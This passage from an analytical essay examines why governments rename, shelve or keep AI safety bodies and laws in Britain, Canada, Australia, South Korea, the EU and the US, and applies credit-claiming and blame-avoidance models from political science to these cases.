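The parties disagreed about whether there had been anything to cancel. Kyle told a Lords committee that November that he had cut nothing, "because the programme did not exist in the first place" (Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024)). He said nobody had been able to show him a DSIT document confirming the funding. The Conservatives answered that officials had expected the department to underspend its budget that year (BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*).

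Both claims could be true, because an underspend in one year would not pay for an £800 million machine. If Kyle was right about the documents, he had inherited a name, a goal and a building, but not the money the plan mainly depended on. That weakens the charge that he vandalised a working plan, but the university had still spent its £31 million believing the plan was real.

On 11 June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer at the same university. It had just announced another £1 billion to expand the country's AI computing power twentyfold (UK government, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*). *UK Government U-turn on Edinburgh supercomputer project* (Villegas, 2025) called the decision a major U-turn. The new machine is planned to be about fifty times as powerful as the current national one, which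 is close to the cancelled machine's specification. Construction had begun by 25 June 2026 (EPCC, *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh*, 2026). The cancelled machine was supposed to be running in 2025.

On paper, Labour's decision caused a ten-month delay. Its real effect depends on whether a Conservative government would have found the money, which nobody can know. The case also shows the risk of judging a cancellation too early. In the autumn of 2024 it looked like abandonment, but by the following summer it looked like an expensive delay.

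### Binding rules in Canada, Australia and South Korea

The British institute depends on voluntary cooperation. Plans to impose legal duties on AI companies have been less successful, often even when the same party stayed in power.

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government in Canada introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger privacy bill. The Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and penalized those that didn't. Critics complained that it left too much for officials to settle later, including the definition of "high-impact". The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament suspended, which ended all unfinished government bills. The Act therefore lapsed without a minister cancelling it or Parliament voting it down.

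Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, also a Liberal, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 Solomon said he would put less weight on regulation and would not revive the Act in its old form. A voluntary code of conduct from 2023 stayed in place, as did the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government had opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. At the end of 2025 Canada still had no binding federal law to replace the Act.

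Australia looks similar, even though its prime minister did not change. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister in Anthony Albanese's Labor government, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The government published a nearly identical voluntary standard the same day so that companies could start early. Labor won re-election in May 2025, but Husic lost his post in the reshuffle.

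His successor, Tim Ayres, published a National AI Plan in December 2025 that left out the mandatory guardrails. Instead, regulators would apply existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, to AI. By then officials had also condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six recommended practices. The government did create an Australian AI Safety Institute, with just under A$30 million, to advise regulators and test advanced systems.

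A reasonable argument for Australia's choice is that a country that already bans misleading products and unlawful discrimination does not necessarily need a second ban for cases involving software. This argument is strongest for familiar harms, because existing consumer law offers little protection against dangers that have not yet appeared. For those, Australia now relies on an institute that has only advisory powers.

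South Korea, by contrast, kept its AI law after a change of government, in far worse political conditions. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The Act places safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, adds duties for "high-impact" uses, and requires companies to label some AI-generated content. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, won the presidency in June 2025. The Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, although Lee's government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

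Lee inherited a law that his own side had voted for, because his Democratic Party already held a majority in the Assembly that passed the Act. So although the Act looks like the best example in the set of a binding plan surviving a change of party, its survival is stronger evidence for the value of getting both parties' votes at the start than for restraint in a new leader.

### The European Commission under one president

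The European Commission has had the same president, Ursula von der Leyen, since December 2019. If new leaders were the main reason for dropping plans, the Commission should have kept its own.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to prove their case in court. On 11 February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. A revised law on defective products, which the EU adopted in 2024, achieves part of the same aim because it covers software and eases the burden of proof in some complex cases. But it does not cover every harm that the directive would have covered, such as discrimination.

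The AI Act is a more important case, because it was already law. It entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting on different dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The rules for such uses were due to apply in August 2026, and the proposal allowed for a delay of up to sixteen months. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The main duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the proposal left them in place.

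That delays one set of instruments but keeps the name and the stated goals. Late standards are a good reason for some delay, though the Commission was also under pressure from industry and Washington to loosen its rules.

In all three cases, the leader or at least the governing party stayed the same, but the official responsible for the policy was new. Von der Leyen stayed, but her second term brought in new commissioners for technology and for justice in December 2024, two months before the withdrawal. Australia had a new industry minister and Canada a new AI minister. The theory that newcomers drop inherited plans might therefore still hold for the officials below the leader, and a study that tracked only presidents and prime ministers would not detect this.

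### Four summits and what outlived them

The international AI summits change hosts every time, so each new host inherits another government's agenda. Later hosts dropped the word "safety" from the title. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. France followed with the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

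The summits' agendas widened along with their titles. The objectives that the UK government reported to Parliament for Bletchley began with a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and a process for international collaboration on safety. Seoul added innovation and inclusion. Paris covered safety alongside jobs, culture and public-interest AI. New Delhi focused mainly on economic and social development, with safety as one of seven working themes.

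There was a fair case for widening the agenda, and doing so did not have to mean dropping safety. A meeting about extreme risks from a handful of American and British laboratories offers little to a country whose main worry is whether it will have any access to the technology. But the ministers had two days, so each new subject left less time for the others. Britain, which had started the series, refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, complaining that it lacked "practical clarity".

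Some earlier pledges fared better than the summits' titles suggest. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks describing how they would handle severe risks. Several of the largest developers met the deadline, and others published late or not at all. The summits had no way to enforce the promise, so a host that wanted to discuss other topics could let it be forgotten.

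The scientific report that countries agreed on at Bletchley is the best example of continuity in the series. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and based its secretariat in the AI Safety Institute. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report before Paris and the second before New Delhi, all with Bengio as chair. Its name changed from a "State of the Science" report to the *International AI Safety Report*, adding the word "safety" when other bodies were dropping it.

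The report, which Sunak's government had commissioned, also helped Kyle, a Labour minister, to justify keeping one of Sunak's goals. When he explained the British institute's new name to Parliament, he cited the report as his reason for monitoring dangers from the models themselves.

The network of testing institutes followed the more usual pattern. Governments agreed to form it at Seoul and launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the members' joint work, which is largely comparing testing methods. It also suits members such as Britain and the United States, whose own institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. But outsiders can no longer tell from the name what the measurement is for.

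### How often is a plan fully abandoned?

The table scores the cases on the same five layers as the American ones.

| Case | Name | Goals | Instruments | People | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2025 | Changed | Bias dropped, crime added | Kept, new team added | Chair kept | Research still published |
| British institute, 2026 | Kept | Kept | Kept, new parent department | Chair kept | Research still published |
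| Edinburgh supercomputer | Changed | Kept | Funding refused, then granted | Same host university | Unclear |
| Canadian AI Act | Dropped | Reordered towards growth | Bill lapsed, voluntary code kept | New minister | Unclear |
| Australian guardrails | Dropped | Reordered towards growth | Legal duties dropped, institute added | New minister | Guidance condensed |
| South Korean AI Act | Kept | Kept | In force, fines deferred | New president | Unclear |
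| EU liability directive | Dropped | Partly kept in product law | Proposal withdrawn | New commissioners | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Kept | Kept | Delay proposed for some duties | New commissioners | Unclear |
| Summit series | Changed each time | Widened | Pledges without enforcement | New host each time | Declarations kept |
| Scientific report | Changed | Kept | New editions | Chair kept | Kept |
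| Network of institutes | Changed | Unclear | Kept | Unclear | Unclear |

The three plans that ended outright, in Canada, Australia and the European Union, were all proposals for binding rules that had not taken effect. The Edinburgh machine, which Labour later revived, had also not yet received its funding when ministers shelved it. None of the testing bodies closed. DSIT did, but its functions went to other departments, so its closure counts as a succession in Hogwood and Peters's sense.

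Full abandonment is not especially rare in this group, but the abandoned plans existed mostly on paper. Organisations that already had staff, budgets and partners were usually relabelled instead. Governments have mostly kept their ability to look for dangers in advanced AI, but several have given up proposed powers to make companies act on what they find. South Korea's law and the EU's AI Act are the main exceptions.

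The table can't give a reliable rate of abandonment, such as three in eleven, because it lists prominent cases, most of which became prominent because something changed. An office that keeps its name, budget and director for three years rarely makes the news, so the selection probably exaggerates change. It could also miss small programmes whose closure went unreported. Some rows overlap too, because the British institute appears twice and houses the secretariat of the scientific report. Calculating a reliable rate would require a full list of the AI bodies and plans that existed on some earlier date, and a record of what happened to each.

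The cases are also not independent. The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, the Commission announced its withdrawal on the 11th, and Kyle renamed the British institute on the 14th, all within a month of Trump's return to office. Several governments were responding to the same international shift away from regulation and towards growth and competition. That shift could have produced a cluster of dropped plans even if no leader had anything to gain by rejecting a predecessor's work.

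## What does a new leader gain by replacing a predecessor's plan?

An international change of mood can explain why several governments changed course within a few weeks of each other in early 2025, but not why Burnham broke up a three-year-old department in July 2026. Political scientists have long suspected that leaders replace plans to get credit for themselves. A leader usually gets more credit for starting a plan than for continuing someone else's, and so can gain by replacing a plan that was working.

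### How credit reaches a leader

Credit-claiming, as Mayhew defined it, only works if somebody sees a good result and connects it with the right person. Few voters could name their country's AI testing institute. The audience for its work is mostly the head of government, party colleagues, journalists, technology companies and officials abroad, a small group with a lot of influence over a minister's career.

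Crediting the right person for the result is harder. Suppose that three years after its launch, an institute finds a dangerous flaw in a new model. The politician who founded the institute can point to the launch, and its director can point to the test. The minister now in charge can only say that he left the institute alone. That may have been the right decision, but it is hard to present as an achievement. If he had renamed and relaunched the institute in his first month, the discovery would look like his.

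A new leader also has little time. Scott (2020) reported in *Why sacking incompetent ministers like Gavin Williamson isn’t always a good idea* that UK cabinet ministers who left a post in the 2010s had held it for 757 days on average, the shortest figure for any full decade since the war. A programme that needs three years to show results will therefore usually show them under a successor.

An announcement brings a new leader immediate attention. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reports that on his first day in office, Burnham abolished the technology department and appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet. Raconteur calls these steps contradictory, and administratively they may be, but both let him show that he had taken charge of AI policy before he had time to achieve anything.

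### A simple model

A small model makes the incentive easier to see. Let V be the value of the old plan and V′ the value of the plan that would replace it. The leader gets only a share, c, of the credit for the old plan, but all the credit for a new one. Switching costs the leader K, in time, favours and the risk of embarrassment. A leader who cares only about credit replaces the old plan when:

V′ − K > c × V

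The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI body. Suppose the old plan is worth 10, the new one is worth 7, and switching loses 2. If the leader gets full credit for the new plan, replacing the old one gives the leader 7 − 2 = 5. If the leader gets 30% of the credit for the old plan, keeping it gives the leader only 3, so the leader replaces it with a worse one. If the leader gets 60%, keeping it gives the leader 6, so the leader keeps the old plan. The leader's choice changes at 50%.

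Short terms in office favour keeping the old plan. Suppose the old plan is already producing results, while the new one has only an even chance of doing so before the leader leaves. Replacing now yields 0.5 × 7 − 2 = 1.5 on average, less than the 3 from keeping. A minister who expects to be gone in two years should therefore prefer a mature inherited programme, unless announcing a new one brings credit by itself. If the theory is right, the choice depends heavily on how much people praise launches.

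The leader's third option is to relabel the old plan. Suppose a new name lowers the leader's payoff by 1 but raises their share of credit for the plan from 0.3 to 0.7. Relabelling then earns the leader 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, compared with 3 for keeping the plan as it is and 5 for replacing it. The public also keeps the better plan. The Institute for Government similarly suggests that if governments are going to keep reorganising, they should perhaps invest in shared services and common platforms so that "public branding" can change at will.

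### Why safety plans earn so little

So far the model assumes that the audience can see everything a plan achieves, which is a bad assumption for safety work. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness, which suggests that nobody gets credit for much of the value of prevention.

Suppose the old plan is a safety programme, still worth 10, but the audience notices only a fifth of its value. Keeping it now earns the leader 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Even with all the credit, the leader would earn only 2, against 5 for a replacement whose benefits everyone can see. A larger share of the credit, which was enough to save the ordinary plan, would therefore not save this one unless the prevented harm also became more visible, for example through published test results. That may be possible, because Gilens and colleagues found that people favour prevention once asked about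 it.

The leader would have little reason to switch to a rival safety programme either, because a fifth of 7 is 1.4, which is less than what the leader would lose by switching. The model therefore predicts that leaders will mostly drop safety plans for other goals, such as growth, rather than for better safety plans. That is roughly what happened to the proposed rules in Canada and Australia, although ministers there might have made the same choice anyway, given the mood of 2025.

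### The test on British agencies

The most direct test of the theory is *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015), which covers UK executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. An executive agency is a semi-independent part of a government department that usually runs a service, as Jobcentre Plus ran Britain's job centres. Each agency has a chief executive who answers for meeting set targets, so researchers can compare how well agencies did with how long they lasted. The University of Exeter's *Chief executive succession and the performance of central government agencies* describes the project that produced the data, which cover each agency's budget, staffing, lifespan, performance and media prominence, as well as the careers of its chief executives.

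James and colleagues used survival models to estimate the *hazard rate*, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, and how that chance varies with circumstances. They looked at changes of government, prime minister and departmental minister, and at whether the politicians overseeing an agency were the ones who had set it up.

James and colleagues conclude that "politics trumps performance". They found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, and that heavy media attention reinforced this. Agencies that did badly against their targets were no more likely to close than those that did well, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on annual budget allocations had some protection.

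These results fit the model closely. A minister gets little of the credit for a predecessor's agency, and media attention gives a replacement a larger audience. An agency with its own income may be harder to close, which raises K. The finding on replacements best supports the charge of churn, because it suggests that replacing agencies disrupted their users without improving results.

*What explains agency heads' length of tenure* (2017), a later paper by the same team, makes it less likely that the targets measured nothing important. It found signs that someone was encouraging the chief executives of poorly performing agencies to retire sooner. It seems that somebody in government was reading the figures, and that bad results had consequences for the person in charge but not for the agency.

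A more serious problem is that the minister who creates an agency is also the person most likely to believe in it. Later ministers may close it because they think it was a mistake. Agencies would then still be safest under their founders, even if no minister cared about credit. James and colleagues' interpretation, that ministers "seek to make their mark", is plausible, and the finding that performance did not matter supports it, but nobody recorded the ministers' reasons for the closures.

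These agencies also differ from AI bodies, whose performance would be harder for a minister to judge. An agency that processes benefit claims can report how many it processes, but a testing institute has no comparable figure for disasters avoided.

### Colleges, regions and industrial strategies

Norris and Adam, in *All Change* (2017), reached a similar conclusion from case histories of three areas of British policy that governments had repeatedly rebuilt: regional government, industrial strategy and further education (colleges and vocational training for people over 16). In further education, they counted 28 major laws, 48 secretaries of state and six departments in charge since the early 1980s, and noted that no organisation had survived longer than a decade.

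Two of these claims do not match the timeline in *All Change*. The timeline lists 48 ministerial terms, but it starts in 1964, and only 31 of the terms run past 1979. Many terms also overlap, because education and employment ministers shared responsibility for further education. That responsibility still changed hands very often, but the figure of 48 ministers in 30 years, which is repeated on the Institute for Government's *All Change* page, appears to cover about fifty years. The timeline also shows one qualifications agency lasting from 1997 to 2011, well over a decade.

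The individual stories are more persuasive than the totals. In the mid-2000s the Learning and Skills Council, which planned and funded training in England, developed a new way of measuring colleges' performance. The government abolished the council while the council was preparing to use the system at scale. A separate Quality Improvement Agency opened in 2006 and closed in 2008, and its successor had lost its funding by 2013.

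Successive governments all wanted training to respond to employers and prepare people for growing industries, yet ministers still replaced their predecessors' organisations. This is evidence against a disagreement about goals, though they may have disagreed about how to reach them.

Norris and Adam blame churn on weak institutional memory, poor long-term planning at the centre of government, policies developed with too little analysis or outside advice, and a habit of abolishing and recreating organisations as "a proxy for demonstrating progress". Only the last is close to credit-claiming. The others would produce churn even among ministers who did not care about their reputations.

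They also show why K can be so low. British ministers could redesign further education without the consent of unions or employers, who share such decisions in some other European countries. Norris and Adam put the cost of creating a new department at £15 million in the first year alone, not counting disruption and lost institutional memory. Taxpayers and staff bear nearly all of that cost, so a reorganisation can benefit the minister who orders it even when the public loses.

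James and colleagues found that heavy media attention made closure by a later minister more likely. *All Change* seems at first to contradict this. Norris and Adam argue that further education suffered partly because the press ignored it, which made reform politically easy. They add that its ministers arguably had a reason to change things, because they were competing for attention with better-known subjects.

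The two can be reconciled because, in the model, attention increases both the credit a leader gets for a new plan and the harm to the leader if the plan is wrong. *Mass Administration Reorganization, Media Attention and the Paradox of Information* (Bertelli and Sinclair, 2015) also describes two effects of attention. An agency's prominence among partisan audiences directly affects its survival, while a high media profile can disrupt the government's normal monitoring of agencies and muddle the decision about whether to keep one. AI bodies have gone from obscurity to prominence in about three years, and it isn't obvious from this research whether that makes them more likely to survive.

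### Other reasons to drop a plan

A leader may have several reasons to replace a plan, and an announcement rarely gives all of them. Four explanations other than credit-claiming are worth considering, and each predicts something that credit-claiming does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What credit-claiming predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere disagreement | Successors who share the founder's views keep the plan | Like-minded successors often replace it too |
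| Supporters' demands | The change gives supporters what they asked for, even if nobody announces it | Leaders publicise the change, even if it delivers little |
| Ignorance of earlier work | Leaders who learn what already exists replace less of it | Learning about it makes little difference |
| Control over staff | Leaders change the people in charge and the reporting lines, perhaps quietly | Leaders change names and hold launches, and the staff may stay |

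Greasley and Hanretty (2016) studied 723 UK agencies between 1985 and 2008 and found that a change of party did not affect the risk of closure. This counts against sincere disagreement as the main cause, because agencies should then be most at risk when the other party takes over. But party is a crude measure of what ministers believe, and two ministers from the same party can disagree sharply about a particular programme.

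Greasley and Hanretty also found more closures under right-wing governments and under heavily indebted ones. Those closures seem to result more from convictions about the size of the state, or from a shortage of money, than from a wish for credit. Their sample covered many types of arm's-length body, while James and colleagues looked only at executive agencies. In *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) warn that studies in this field differ in their methods and in how they define termination, so it would be a mistake to combine their results as if they measured the same thing.

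A leader's wish to satisfy supporters is hard to separate from a wish for credit, because supporters are part of the audience. The difference depends on whether supporters care about the content of the change or about who made it. A company that wants a reporting rule removed will be content if that happens without publicity, while a politician seeking credit would want to announce it.

The evidence for ignorance is fairly good. For the Institute for Government's *How to abolish a public body* (2023), researchers interviewed officials involved in six abolitions. Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'* reports their finding that ministers and civil servants often decided to close a body without properly understanding why it existed or its basis in law. The researchers wrote that "haste can be mistaken for effectiveness." Some abolitions still went well, including the merger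 of Jobcentre Plus into its parent department, so a badly informed decision is not always wrong.

A proposal in *All Change* could help to test this explanation. Norris and Adam want every new policy proposal to describe earlier approaches and what the department has learned from them. This should reduce needless replacement if the cause is ignorance of those approaches, but not if ministers are seeking credit. The two causes could also work together, since a minister who expects no credit for an old programme has little reason to read about it.

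The paper on agency heads found no evidence that a change in political control made the chief executives of British agencies more likely to leave. Ministers who wanted loyal people in those posts do not seem to have used changes of government to get them. That result doesn't carry over easily to the United States, where presidents routinely choose agency leaders.

### How well does this explain the AI renamings?

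The American testing centre's first renaming, in June 2025, fits credit-claiming reasonably well, because Lutnick's announcement promised more change than the centre's tools underwent. But he also narrowed its goals towards security and competition, as a sincere critic would have done. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because his task list kept too much of the old programme to have been written by someone unfamiliar with it.

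The third name, in autumn 2026, is stranger because it replaced one that Trump's own Commerce Secretary had chosen, so there was no political rival's credit to take over. Trump had promoted the new term himself and put it to an online vote, which looks like a more personal kind of credit-claiming. The centre's partnerships continued. In late October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that helps government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the centre. A partner's benchmark does not replace the centre's own reports, which had stopped months earlier, but it suggests that the new name did not interrupt this part of the work.

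The request that the centre's officials report informally to the White House is better explained by a desire for control over staff than by a desire for credit. It can't have been meant to win public credit, because it was never announced and became public only through the anonymous officials in the ABC News story. So the renaming and the new reporting line probably had different motives, even though they came within weeks of each other.

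In Britain, Kyle's renaming of the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 resembles the low-effort relabelling in the model, because most of the institute's work carried on. He probably did not act out of ignorance, since he arranged for the work on bias that the institute dropped to continue elsewhere.

Burnham is a harder case because Sunak founded both the institute that Burnham built on and the department that he abolished, so the founder's identity can't explain both decisions. Dunlop argues that if Burnham doubted the department could work effectively, he should have backed it. In the model's terms, that would have meant putting effort into something for which Sunak kept much of the credit. Burnham's share of any credit for the institute's work was larger because the institute could support his own proposal for an international agreement.

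That explanation is neat, but anyone who can choose the value of c after seeing what a leader did can make the model fit almost any decision. *On credit and blame* (2017) points out that researchers often invoke the two motives while using the terms in different ways, and that the motives' component parts are poorly understood. A fair test would estimate c beforehand, for example by asking journalists and officials who deserves the credit for a particular institute, and then observe what the next minister does with that institute.

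## How does the wish to avoid blame affect an inherited plan?

A minister who takes over an AI testing programme has to think about blame as well as credit. If a dangerous model gets through testing, reporters will ask who was in charge and what that person had changed. Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about winning praise. This can lead a successor to scrap a plan they would otherwise have kept, but it can also lead them to keep a rival's programme that earns them no credit.

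### From voters' losses to politicians' caution

Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, adds that voters are not only sensitive to losses but also pay more attention to bad news than to good. If a reform gives £100 each to a million voters and takes £100 each from another million, the losers will be angrier than the winners are grateful. The losers will also hear more about it, so the politician responsible will lose more support than they gain. Weaver concluded in 1986 that politicians will give up control over a decision that could expose them to blame, even when it also offers a good opportunity to claim credit.

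Several strategies on Weaver's list suit a leader with an inherited plan. The leader can keep the plan off the agenda, so that nobody asks whether it works, or blame it for present troubles. The leader can also hand the decision to a commission. In the early 1980s, a commission under President Reagan worked out a rescue of the US pension system. The rescue became law in 1983 and stabilised the system's finances for several decades. But the commission nearly failed, even though the system was within months of being unable to pay full benefits. Weaver judges that such commissions fail far more often than they succeed.

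Politicians can also write unpopular changes into law years ahead, so that they take effect under a later government. Several European countries did this by tying pensions automatically to rising life expectancy and worsening pension finances. Swedish and German politicians softened the scheduled cuts as elections approached, but did not remove them entirely. A plan is vulnerable if the people who inherit it can foresee when it will impose visible losses on voters.

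### Before and after an accident

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* sorts the ways officials avoid blame into three types. They can manage presentation (by spin, excuses or a change of subject), move responsibility to others, or choose policies and routines that carry little liability. The minister responsible for an AI testing centre might play down a bad result, give the job of testing to an intelligence agency, or avoid promising that the centre will test every model.

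*Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) distinguishes how officials avoid blame before and after something goes wrong. Beforehand, they mostly use low-liability policies to keep a problem out of the news, and delegation to make sure others will share the blame if it is reported. After an accident, starting either one would no longer look credible, so officials turn to presentation, which can include opening an inquiry, proposing a symbolic reform or demoting a subordinate.

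Precautions against blame can make it harder to claim credit. An official who has delegated a task, for example, cannot easily claim credit when it goes well. Officials therefore save these precautions for areas they see, rightly or wrongly, as dangerous. After an accident, they no longer have to weigh avoiding blame against claiming credit, and Hinterleitner and Sager expect them to use every means they have of avoiding blame.

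Public blame also requires a loss that people notice and somebody they hold responsible for it. This is why abolishing a safety programme can be riskier for a politician than neglecting one. Dozens of people share the responsibility for a disaster that follows years of slow underfunding, but a disaster that follows an order abolishing the programme can be blamed on the person who signed it.

### Why the motive pushes both ways

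The wish to avoid blame can lead a leader to keep one inherited plan and drop another, as a rough calculation shows. The blame a leader can expect is the chance of a bad event during their term, multiplied by the size of the loss and by the share of responsibility that people will assign to them. The numbers here are invented, like those in the earlier model of credit.

Suppose an accident would do 100 units of political damage. If the leader keeps the inherited tests, an accident has a 4 percent chance of happening during their term and they would get a fifth of the blame, so their expected damage is 0.04 × 100 × 0.2 = 0.8 units. If they remove the tests, the chance rises to 6 percent and their share of the blame rises to four-fifths, so their expected damage is 0.06 × 100 × 0.8 = 4.8 units. A leader who cares only about avoiding blame would therefore keep the tests.

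Now suppose that the predecessor also promised in public to test every major model before release. The successor has an even chance of missing that target, would lose 10 units by missing it, and could not blame anyone else. This adds 5 units to the expected loss from keeping the whole plan, bringing it to 5.8, compared with 4.8 for scrapping it. The predecessor probably made the promise to show commitment, but it now gives the successor a reason to scrap the tests.

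The leader can do better by keeping the tests and withdrawing the promise. The loss is then 0.8 plus any loss from criticism of the withdrawal, which is better than scrapping the plan as long as the criticism adds less than 4. We should therefore expect leaders who want to avoid blame to often keep a protection but remove the means of checking on it.

The balance changes again if both accident risks double. Scrapping the plan then leads to a loss of 9.6, compared with 6.6 for keeping all of it, including the promise. A frightened leader would rather risk missing a target than be responsible for removing the tests.

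Credit-claiming leads to different expectations on several points.

| | If credit is the main motive | If blame is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Plans most at risk | Those that people associate with somebody else | Those with public targets the leader may miss, or that can take the blame for present troubles |
| Manner of the change | A launch or a new name | A quiet withdrawal, or a deadline allowed to pass |
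| Who takes the decision | The leader, in person | A commission, or several agencies together |
| The leader's own earlier plans | Mostly safe | At risk once they look likely to fail |
| When a danger becomes obvious | A new programme with the leader's stamp on it | An old protection kept or restored, even a rival's |

Research on British executive agencies only partly supports the blame account. James and colleagues did not find that poorly performing agencies closed more often, as we would expect if missed targets were a strong reason to drop an inherited body. The pressure seems to have fallen on the agencies' chief executives instead, which looks more like the demotion of a subordinate that Hinterleitner and Sager describe. A minister who can replace the chief executive may not need to close the agency.

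### What experiments show about blame

A separate question is whether blaming a predecessor's plan would work on the public. To test the general tactic of shifting blame, Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, surveyed Americans from a nationally representative panel and further samples recruited online. They described a real or invented crisis and randomly assigned respondents to see the elected executive accept responsibility, shift it to others, or do neither. They then asked whether respondents approved of the executive, would vote for them and thought them a good leader.

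Executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it. Deflecting blame either made no difference or did harm, even after Miller and Reeves allowed for partisanship and the severity of the crisis. Accepting blame seemed to help because it made executives look like stronger leaders.

This finding is a problem for any politician who plans to respond to an AI accident by blaming the last government. It is less of a problem for Weaver's theory, which is about what politicians fear, because they may fear the wrong thing or choose the wrong remedy. Executives in the experiments still did better when there was no crisis, so politicians still have an incentive to prevent one or hide it. The experiments also dealt with executives explaining a crisis, which is a different situation from a successor deciding whether to keep a plan.

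*The politics of distributing blame and credit* (Schönhage, Bækgaard and Geys, 2023) surveyed 1,073 Norwegian local politicians in late 2020, about 90 percent of the panel approached. Half, chosen at random, read that their municipality's schools were doing better than those of comparable neighbours, and the other half read that they were doing worse. Some, selected in a second random split, were also reminded that school results matter to voters. Everyone then chose the main explanations for the results from a list and ranked who was responsible.

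Most gave answers that had little to do with party politics. Across both versions, 86 percent named school staff and 61 percent named parents, while 44 percent named regional or national government, 37 percent the local governing coalition and 23 percent the local opposition. Members of the governing coalition named themselves more often than outsiders named them when results were good, as credit-claiming would suggest. But they also did so when results were bad, and they did not shift blame to the opposition.

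Partisan blame appeared when politicians judged higher levels of government. Those whose party was outside the national government were more likely to hold these levels responsible for poor results than for good ones, and those whose party was in it did the reverse. The reminder about voters had no significant effect. Either the politicians already had voters in mind, or elections affect these judgements less than the theory assumes.

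An AI minister's predecessor is in some ways like that national government, since both affect results in ways the incumbent can't control, and both may belong to another party. But nobody in the experiment had to judge a predecessor, and participants were responding anonymously to a made-up report. Schönhage and colleagues also stress that Norwegian local politics works by consensus. British and American politicians have stronger reasons to blame the other side, so they may not show the same restraint.

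### The halt to the American centre's reports

In June 2026, the US testing centre was ordered to stop publishing. This looks at first like what officials trying to avoid blame would prefer, because testing could continue but outsiders lost their means of checking it. Nobody staged a launch, and *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the news to unnamed people, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for credit.

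Public reports create liability. If the centre publishes a finding that a model can break into hospital networks, and somebody later uses the model to do it, everyone can see what the government knew and when. Without the report, the loss would be the same, but it would be harder to establish who was responsible.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that officials had also withheld the voluntary testing framework after finalising it in August. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the records, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as still only "very partly" revealed. Despite an agreement that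 September, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

National security explains much of this equally well, and officials tied the halt to the new security arrangements. Because the halt covered every report, it can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. If officials had released some reports and withheld others, their selection would have helped show whether they were withholding information that could help an attacker, even if it flattered the government, or information that was embarrassing, even if it was harmless.

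PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to answer to a White House office, which counts against blame avoidance as an explanation. A president wary of blame would keep the centre at a distance, so that the Commerce Department would be held responsible for any failure. Closer involvement makes a bad result harder to disown, so the request better fits a wish for control.

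Secrecy has also attracted blame, including a Republican senator's complaint and the lawsuit. Officials may have misjudged how much blame it would bring, or accepted a small, certain amount to avoid more later. The second explanation fits almost any unpopular secret, so it should not count for much without supporting documents.

### The return of pre-release access

In January 2025, when Trump cancelled the requirement that AI developers report to the government, many politicians still saw a serious AI-enabled cyberattack as a remote risk. By June 2026, new models had shown strong hacking ability, and he signed an order asking developers for access to their models before release. This change corresponds to the doubling of risk in the calculation above. An attack using a model that no official had examined would have been easy to blame on his earlier revocation.

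The order's design also fits a wish to avoid blame. Several agencies share the work, so none would carry all the responsibility for a failure. Developers take part voluntarily and the order rules out any licence requirement, so officials could say after an accident that they had no power to stop the release. The same wish helps explain why the order looks so different from Biden's. Weaver warns that politicians who attack a position will find it hard to adopt later without looking like hypocrites. Trump had spent more than a year denouncing Biden's rules, and a voluntary scheme allowed him to restore some government scrutiny without bringing those rules back.

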